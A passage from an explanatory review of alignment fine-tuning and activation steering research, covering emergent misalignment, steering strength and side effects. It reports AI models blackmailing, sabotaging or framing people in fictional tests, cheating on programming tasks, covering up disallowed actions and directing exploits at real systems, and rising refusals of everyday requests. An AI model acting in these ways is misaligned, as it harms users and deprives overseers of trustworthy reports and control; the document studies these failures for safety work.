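Adding ten good answers on other subjects changes the odds. If the narrow character would always give these answers, and the generally bad character would give each with probability one half, the odds shift toward the narrow character by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making it about ten times as likely as the general one. Real training adjusts weights in small steps instead of choosing between two characters, but the calculation shows why examples from one field alone can't confine a change to that field.

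The same reasoning suggests that including warm answers that firmly correct the user in the training data should limit the damage from warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using such examples, such as skilled therapists' responses, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step training takes at each point, could produce a model that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules and found no meaningful difference. In most of their tests across models and datasets, misalignment rose as training loss fell, so a model that had learned the examples better also tended to behave worse elsewhere.

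This supports, but does not prove, the idea that the general solution is the easier one. A different schedule gives the model no new information about where the bad behaviour should stop, and the search covered only one model and one set of examples. A developer may be able to limit the side effect by stopping training early, but the model will then learn less of the intended behaviour.

### When developers want the change to spread

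If a model can generalise from bad car advice to bad behaviour, it might also generalise from good behaviour in one field to good behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks, and rewarded answers that showed those traits. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

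The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and beneficial behaviour, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, the researchers used only health conversations for the added 5 per cent. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on programming tasks that can't be completed honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

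One drawback of this spread was that the refusal rate on everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Jagadeesh and colleagues give no target for refusals, so whether the model became too cautious is a matter of judgement, but few developers would want ordinary requests to fail nearly twice as often. The extra refusals don't explain the other gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

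Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model directly on examples of good behaviour can generalise poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of their tests, which were fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. After they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always did the right thing, the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

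Training on better answers to similar dilemmas eventually cut the rate to about 1 per cent, but it took roughly 85 million tokens. Training on 3 million tokens of very different text, conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical problem, worked as well. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on such situations and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

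OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports negative results. Researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI after general pre-training but before the final training. The model became less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored similarly to models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

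Good results in tests don't guarantee good behaviour in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. *Teaching Claude Why* may also make alignment training look more reliable than it usually is, because Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe techniques that had worked surprisingly well. Similarly, published examples of emergent misalignment may overstate how often narrow fine-tuning affects other behaviour, since researchers are less likely to write a paper about it when the effects stay narrow.

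### What decides whether a change spreads?

The experiments in which researchers wanted a trait to spread suggest that what the examples have in common besides the desired action matters. In Kutasov and colleagues' test, examples in which the AI only did the right thing had little effect, while answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The effect of the advice conversations also depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. An example that shows only an action fits many explanations of why the AI acted that way, and adding the reasons rules some of them out.

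To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they chose for the comparison, while the model trained with the original reward improved on seven. The broad improvement therefore depended on which answers the training reinforced, and exposure to difficult conversations was not enough to produce it.

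A model's earlier training can also change how fine-tuning affects its other behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. Two models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. A developer therefore can't work out a training set's side effects from its contents alone.

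Later training can remove the effect, as in OpenAI's negative results, but the benefits of Anthropic's stories and documents survived reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some signs that a broad trait can resist later changes. When they fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model trained without the reinforcement learning stage. Because that model had no such stage at all, the protection may come from long training in general and not from the beneficial traits.

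The effects of training can also depend on features of the prompts that a developer might regard as irrelevant. Claude misbehaved more in one of Anthropic's fictional tests when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a task. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats substantially reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the model had no use for the tools in those chats.

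Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity inside the model by comparing the activations that training and test questions produced before fine-tuning. The more these activations overlapped at the last token of the question, the more similarly fine-tuning later shifted them. The activations from before fine-tuning also accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between test questions in how harmless the model's answers were afterwards. A developer could use such a measurement to choose which behaviours to check first.

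## What happens as a steering vector is made stronger?

A set of fine-tuning examples shows a model how strongly to express a trait, but a developer can multiply a steering vector by any number, including numbers that push the model's activations far outside the range they had during training.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours. For each one, they wrote five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral answers. They combined every prompt with 20 questions, ran the 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at layer 15. The steering vector, v, was the difference between the two groups' average activations. During generation, they added αv to the activations at that layer.

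Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for warm texts and (2, 2) for cold ones. The steering vector would be the difference between those averages, (2, −1). Steering at α = 1 adds that full difference, moving an activation of (3, 2) to (5, 1). At α = 10 it becomes (23, −8), which probably resembles nothing the model produced in training. The vector also contains any accidental differences between the two groups of texts, and α multiplies those as well.

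### Golden Gate Claude

An early public example of a concept strengthened too far came in May 2024, when Anthropic let people talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

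The feature came from a sparse autoencoder rather than a difference of averages, and the researchers clamped it, holding its value at a fixed level instead of adding a multiple of a vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the 2024 paper behind the demonstration, reports that when they held the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Holding a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

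Anthropic's demonstration shows a middle stage of excessive steering, in which the sentences still make sense but have less and less to do with the question. It didn't overshoot its target, because Anthropic wanted the effect to be obvious.

### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how a model's predictions should change as α grows. It starts with a drastically simplified language model whose vocabulary is divided into equal groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every text contains tokens from only one group. The probability of each next token depends only on whether it belongs to the text's group, and is higher if it does.

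The simplified model stores one activation for each text and converts it into token scores in a single linear step, with no attention and no stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. In return for these assumptions, they get an exact formula for the effect of steering:

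new probability of a token = old probability × exp(α × M) ÷ Z

M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after texts that express the target concept than after the comparison texts. It is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The formula is the same as the one for idealised RLHF, with α in place of β and M in place of the reward, but it applies to one token at a time rather than to a whole answer.

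Suppose we steer a model towards joy. Before steering, "joyful" has a probability of 0.1 per cent and an M of 3, "glad" has a probability of 2 per cent and an M of 2, and every other token has an M of 0.

| α | "joyful" | "glad" | Both joy words | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 47.0% | 94.3% | 5.7% |
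| 4 | 72.9% | 26.7% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 4.7% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

"Glad" peaks at about 52 per cent near α = 2.5 and then declines, even though it is a target word. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. That average rises with α because tokens with a high M keep gaining probability, and it eventually exceeds every M except the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token rises and then falls in this way, except those with the highest M, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. At some range of strengths, the target words should therefore have gained a lot while no single word dominates, although this range varies between prompts.

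The combined probability of the joy words rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100 per cent. The theory predicts this S-shape for any target concept.

To measure the damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next in a text. A lower value means better prediction. For small α, they find:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × α² × average variance of M

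The variance measures how much M differs among the tokens that the unsteered model predicts. The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible cross-entropy, where a very small change in either direction makes almost no difference. In the joy example, going from α = 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the damage, from about 0.0005 to 0.0020, but only doubles the gain in joy words, from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Weak steering therefore does little damage, and each further step adds more than the last. But cross-entropy on ordinary text counts every departure from that text as damage, so if a developer wants more joyful answers, part of the measured damage is the change they asked for.

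Real transformers normalise their activations (rescale them to a standard size) before producing token scores, so a very strong steering vector can almost erase the difference between prompts. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 3) and (3, −1), and the steering vector is (1, 1). Rescaled to length 1, the activations are (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.32), which point in very different directions. If we add 100 times the steering vector to the original activations before rescaling, they become (0.70, 0.71) and (0.72, 0.69), which are nearly the same.

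Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength α grows, a steered transformer's predictions approach a distribution that depends only on the steering vector v. The later layers can't reverse this, because they normalise their inputs and so add only a limited amount, while the added term αv grows without limit. At extreme strengths, the model gives the same response to every question, and the damage levels off because the predictions have stopped changing.

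### Why a cautious search can jump past the target

An S-curve makes it hard to predict the effect of the next step from the effect of the last. Suppose a trait appears in 1 per cent of a model's answers without steering, and each equal step in α multiplies its odds by 4.

| Steps in α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the trait | 1.0% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 39.3% | 72.1% | 91.2% | 97.6% |

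The first step adds 3 percentage points and the fourth adds 33. If the target is 50 per cent, a developer who takes one step at a time goes from 39 to 72 per cent on the fourth step and overshoots by 22 points. A developer who extrapolates in a straight line from the second step, which added 10 points, would expect to reach the target in another 3.6 steps, but taking them would bring the trait to 96 per cent.

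The assumption that each step multiplies the odds by the same factor fits some real data well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and modelled the result as a sum:

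log-odds of the persona's answer = starting value + slope × α + evidence from the examples

Across five personas, the fitted model's predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The sum also implies that a prompt can bring a language model to the steep part of the curve before any steering begins. A small α that has no effect after a neutral prompt may then change most of the answers.

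These curves show how often a trait appears, not how strong it is. A rate of 50 per cent could mean that every answer is mildly narcissistic, or that half are normal and half are extreme, and yes-or-no questions can't distinguish the two. A developer who wants every answer to be slightly warmer therefore also needs to measure intensity.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using 12 concepts that included joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. For each concept they had another model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison set was either 500 texts that expressed the opposite or 500 that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt.

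The probabilities of individual tokens rose, peaked and fell as predicted across the models and concepts. At a steering strength of α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included words like "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "brilliant" and "superior" for sycophancy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at high strengths.

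The evidence for the S-curve was weaker. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each answer expressed the concept. They described the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering toward lying gave messier curves than steering toward joy. At some strengths the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, and the answers degenerated into text with no clear link to the concept.

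Some of the irregularities were the judge's errors. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured share of evil answers rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge examples of related words that should not count removed most of this false rise.

### When more steering produces less of the trait

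Bas and Novak found a different relationship between steering strength and its effect. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards their 50 behaviours, which included personality traits, personas such as pirates and vegans, deception, double spacing and public figures such as Marie Curie. They tried strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour, its coherence and its relevance to the question.

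As steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. For relevance, steered answers averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

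For most behaviours, the trait score fell overall across the range of strengths tested, which may be partly because the range started high. A strength of 1 already moves an activation by the full gap between the positive and negative examples. Jin and colleagues needed strengths of only around 1 to bring three traits to 60 out of 100. They used a different model and different vectors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the strengths Bas and Novak tried were too high to be useful.

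The peak also depended on the quality of the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths and broke down later. This is probably because an average over few examples contains more accidental differences, which α amplifies. How clearly the positive and negative examples differed did not predict how well a behaviour responded to steering (correlation −0.05).

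Some findings about types of behaviour are hard to reconcile. When steering was tested at different strengths, personality traits had lower peaks than personas such as pirates and vegans. But in a separate comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and only 67.1 on those personas. The inverted U is therefore better supported than any ranking of behaviours.

If the trait score follows an inverted U as α increases, two strengths can produce the same score. Suppose the target is 60 and the answers score 40. If α is below the value where the score peaks, the developer should raise it. If α is above that value, the steering has undershot the target because α is too high, and raising it would lower the score further. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the trait score alone, but a low coherence score suggests that α is too high.

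### Why one curve keeps rising and the other turns down

The theory and the inverted U conflict less than they appear to, because they are based on different measurements. The theory adds up the probabilities of tokens linked to a concept, whether or not the tokens form a sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly told their judge to answer yes if any word in the text was linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so an answer that repeated "laughter" fifty times would count as joyful. Bas and Novak's judge scored how well the whole answer showed the behaviour, so an answer that repeated "vegan" fifty times would not score well for promoting veganism.

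Very strong steering can also remove the trait's vocabulary. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) includes a sample made up almost entirely of words like "just", "it" and "right". The sample's coherence score had dropped by 90 points and its trait score by almost 10.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two effects by measuring probabilities instead of judging generated text. For each prompt they prepare two well-formed answers that differ in the concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and calculate:

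preference = log P(positive review) − log P(negative review)

If steering makes the model more likely to write nonsense, both reviews become less probable, and if their probabilities fall by the same factor, the difference stays the same. A second measure, utility, is based on the sum of the two probabilities and falls when the model moves away from sensible answers altogether. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined as the strength grew in either direction. Fine-tuning a small part of each model and scaling the resulting weight changes up or down produced much the same curves, so the trade-off is not unique to steering vectors.

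As steering gets stronger, the trait can become more common among coherent answers while the share of answers that are coherent falls. Multiplying the two can give an inverted U. The next table uses the trait's frequency among coherent answers from the earlier example and an assumed share of coherent answers at each strength. It also assumes that a judge finds the trait only in coherent text.

| Steps in α | Trait among coherent answers | Coherent answers | Answers judged to show the trait |
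|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 95% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 80% | 57.7% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 40% | 39.1% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 5% | 5.0% |

The underlying tendency towards the trait never reverses, yet the judged score for the trait falls by more than 50 points after its peak. This explanation fits the results, but the studies used different models, vectors and judges. Scoring the same outputs under both sets of instructions would be a firmer test.

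A trait score can also keep rising while the text gets worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The match with the intended type improved for all seven as α grew, so a developer who tracked only the match would have kept increasing α. But the score for fluency and format fell at high strengths.

### Coherence can fail before standard tests notice

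In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) amplified and suppressed six traits, including evil, humour and helplessness, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strong steering reduced coherence in both directions, but coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait, probably because an extremely evil or helpless answer is further from the model's usual output than a neutral one. A strength that is safe for suppressing a trait may therefore be too high for amplifying it.

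Standard tests were poor at detecting incoherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the model's free-form answers had become incoherent. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct token, so errors can't build up as they can in a long answer. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell as they steered towards evil, perhaps because they used greater strengths. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model, didn't track coherence reliably either, perhaps partly because repetitive text is easy to predict.

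The model lost less coherence when Izawa and colleagues steered only three attention heads instead of the full activation. This supports their view that some of the damage comes from amplifying unrelated information rather than from strengthening the trait itself.

Newer and larger models can also lose coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Qwen3.6-27B uniformly towards honesty or compassion at high strengths raised cross-entropy and lowered judged coherence.

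### Models that recover, or break down first

Stronger steering doesn't always move a model to the target. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task and found that some corrected themselves partway through an answer, writing something like "wait, that's not right" and returning to the subject while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8 per cent of cases, and smaller models did it less often. When the researchers switched off 26 internal features linked to the behaviour, the model made more than one attempt at an answer 25 per cent less often.

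Such recoveries are rare. A model may also become incoherent before the intended change appears. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, describes an informal experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The author had Claude build a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk", then used it while asking what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). With enough steering, the smaller models answered "owl". The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength would have worked.

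The experiment used one simple kind of vector and only a few questions. It also tested whether steering could override a fact the models had learned, which may be much harder than changing their tone. The author suspects that larger models spread factual recall over more layers, so a vector added at one point has less influence on the answer.

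## Which other behaviours does activation steering disturb?

Steering can change traits the developer wanted to leave alone, even at a strength that leaves the text coherent. For example, a vector for warmth might also make the model agree with users more often. Researchers call this entanglement. It can come from the examples used to build the vector or from the way the model stores its features.

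### Why a vector for one trait carries others

A steering vector built from a difference of averages contains every average difference between the two sets of examples. Suppose the warm texts score 2 points higher than the cold ones on warmth, and also 0.63 points higher on agreement, because friendly people contradict each other less. If the model stores the two traits in perpendicular directions, with one unit of activation per point, the steering vector is (2, 0.63).

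The cosine measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The agreement direction is (0, 1), so its cosine with the steering vector is:

0.63 ÷ √(2² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.3

Steering toward warmth also raises agreement almost a third as much, even though the two directions are 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3). At α = 2, steering adds 4 points of warmth and 1.26 points of agreement.

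Using warm and cold texts that agree with the user equally often would fix this case, because the vector would then be (2, 0). But a model's own directions for two traits can also overlap. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, while researchers have found millions of features in larger models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that features tend to cluster, so steering towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once.

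Some steering vectors overlap heavily. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic writing, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert writing. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the vectors for coordination and power have a correlation of 0.87.

A low cosine doesn't guarantee that two vectors have separate effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector for sycophancy with vectors for personas that tend to be critical. The cosines all had an absolute value below 0.17, yet steering with the best persona vectors achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect. Finding side effects therefore requires measuring what the model writes.

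### How common are side effects?

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers could reliably steer 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. For each of these, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, from suppression to amplification. They used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent. Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

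Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, or between a third and a half of those tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. A developer steering an unsteered model in one direction would see about half as much. A few changes were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

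Many of the changes made answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects. Steering towards initiative, for instance, also made the model give more examples. The size of a side effect depended much more on which behaviour the researchers measured than on which one they steered, so some behaviours seem to shift easily whatever the developer is trying to change.

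The side effects between two behaviours could also have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict such cases because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports an asymmetry in fine-tuning too, where training a model for spitefulness changed its reasoning style far more than training its reasoning style changed its spitefulness.

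These results depend heavily on the judge. A second model ranked the answers similarly, but when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings matched closely on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, used established tests instead. They grouped 17 datasets into seven "safety perspectives": harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours (such as sycophancy and favouring a brand), reasoning, epistemic integrity (such as avoiding common misconceptions) and normative judgment (moral and political questions). They steered three models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and measured the side effects on everything else as:

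entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring removes the direction of each change, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size, and large changes count for more. If one score out of ten moves by 30 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 9.5 points, the same as if all ten had moved by 9.5.

Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most. Entanglement for the most affected perspective exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 per cent in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning scores would have missed most of the side effects.

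The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods that targeted the same behaviour could also have side effects on different behaviours. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected vectors that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled.

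### Three kinds of specificity

A test of unrelated abilities can miss changes close to the trait being steered. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity, the extent to which steering changes only the intended property, into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay as they were.
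- Robustness specificity means that those related behaviours also hold up in unfamiliar or misleading situations.

Language models can ignore a document in the prompt and answer from memory. In one experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to follow the document, even when it contradicted what the models had learned. If a document said that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, the steered model was supposed to answer "Duke", although Arkansas won. It should still have answered "Arkansas" when there was no document, or when the document was irrelevant because it gave only the winner of the 1996 championship.

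The table gives each model's accuracy before steering and, in brackets, the change in percentage points across five steering methods.

| Model | Follows an altered document | Correct with no document | Correct despite an irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 35% (+17 to +22) | 49% (−6 to +3) | 46% (−25 to −21) |
| Qwen-7B | 55% (+21 to +27) | 42% (−3 to +5) | 25% (−24 to −17) |
| Llama-3B | 52% (+8 to +15) | 32% (−7 to 0) | 22% (−18 to −14) |
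| Gemma-2B | 55% (+8 to +14) | 18% (−4 to +2) | 14% (−13 to −10) |

Steering worked, and accuracy without a document barely changed. But every method made every model much worse at ignoring an irrelevant document, and Gemma-2B almost never answered correctly when given one. General knowledge and maths scores mostly held up, although one method lowered Llama-8B's MMLU score by 27 points.

The examples used to build the vectors may explain this failure. Some questions came with an altered document and others with no document, but none came with an irrelevant one. A vector that makes the model use any text in the prompt therefore fits these examples as well as one that makes it use the text only if it answers the question. The result is close to an overshoot, since the models came to rely on documents more than intended.

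Goyal and Daumé and other researchers have also found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Steering social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering systematically. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, and varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to scores on tests of general and medical knowledge, but the scores fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features.

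Side effects appeared even when steering stayed between −5 and 5. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from the bottom of that range to the top raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic had labelled the features according to the texts in which they were active, and the labels were not a reliable guide to the effects of amplifying them. However, a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias tested without lowering accuracy.

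The study used multiple-choice questions and only ten samples per question, so the smaller differences are uncertain. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an essay published the following month, argues that many steering papers either don't measure lost performance or underestimate it.

Later work supports Anthropic's finding of off-target effects more than its idea of a single safe range. When Siu and colleagues steered against bias, hallucination rates changed unpredictably in two of their models. In one setting, steering that reduced Qwen's implicit bias (measured by stereotyped answers) could also increase its explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements). Ong and colleagues found that the highest steering strength that kept Gemma-3-4B's text fluent varied more than sevenfold between behaviours. Their vectors and test of damage differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't directly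 contradict Anthropic's result. But Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores can hold steady while free-form answers become incoherent, which suggests that Anthropic's range may have been too wide.

Fine-tuning may make bias harder to steer precisely. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the result matters because the assistants people use are fine-tuned.

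### Steered summaries

Side effects are sometimes limited. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers. They built vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, then checked whether steering one property changed the others. It generally didn't, except that steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative. Steering sentiment barely affected toxicity. This makes sense because toxic text is usually negative, but most negative text isn't toxic.

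Ong and colleagues found dozens of side effects, perhaps partly because they measured more behaviours. A study that tracked only four properties would not detect that a vector made summaries more formal or less cautious. A summary also has to follow its source, which leaves less room for other traits to change than an open-ended answer does.

But strong steering did make summaries less faithful to their sources. Models steered towards positive sentiment sometimes invented good news, and those steered towards negative sentiment invented bad news. Steering for readability caused fewer inventions, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts. Even so, faithfulness eventually fell, according to a language-model judge's scores for 250 summaries.

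| Steering strength | Simplicity (0 to 1) | Faithfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

A strength of 0.5 gave all the available simplicity at almost no cost, so anything above 1 only did harm.

Prompting for the same properties had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries, but it was weaker than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt for optimism and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control, which favours prompting when a developer wants a moderate change. In Anthropic's preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, however, prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering.

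### Do side effects grow with the dose?

In the two-dimensional example, agreement and warmth both rise in proportion to the steering strength, α. Halving α halves both increases, so agreement still rises almost a third as much as warmth. Lowering α makes this kind of side effect smaller but doesn't make the steering more precise.

Ong and colleagues' measurements roughly fit this picture. Within the range where text stayed fluent, a straight line described most of the significant side effects well. A statistical test rejected the straight line for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, but allowing the line to curve improved the fit only slightly.

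Their method would miss some side effects, though, because it tests for a steady rise or fall as strength goes from negative to positive. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, faithfulness was 0.68 at a strength of −2, 0.93 at 0 and 0.69 at 2. A straight line fitted to these points is almost flat, so a large loss in both directions would look like no effect.

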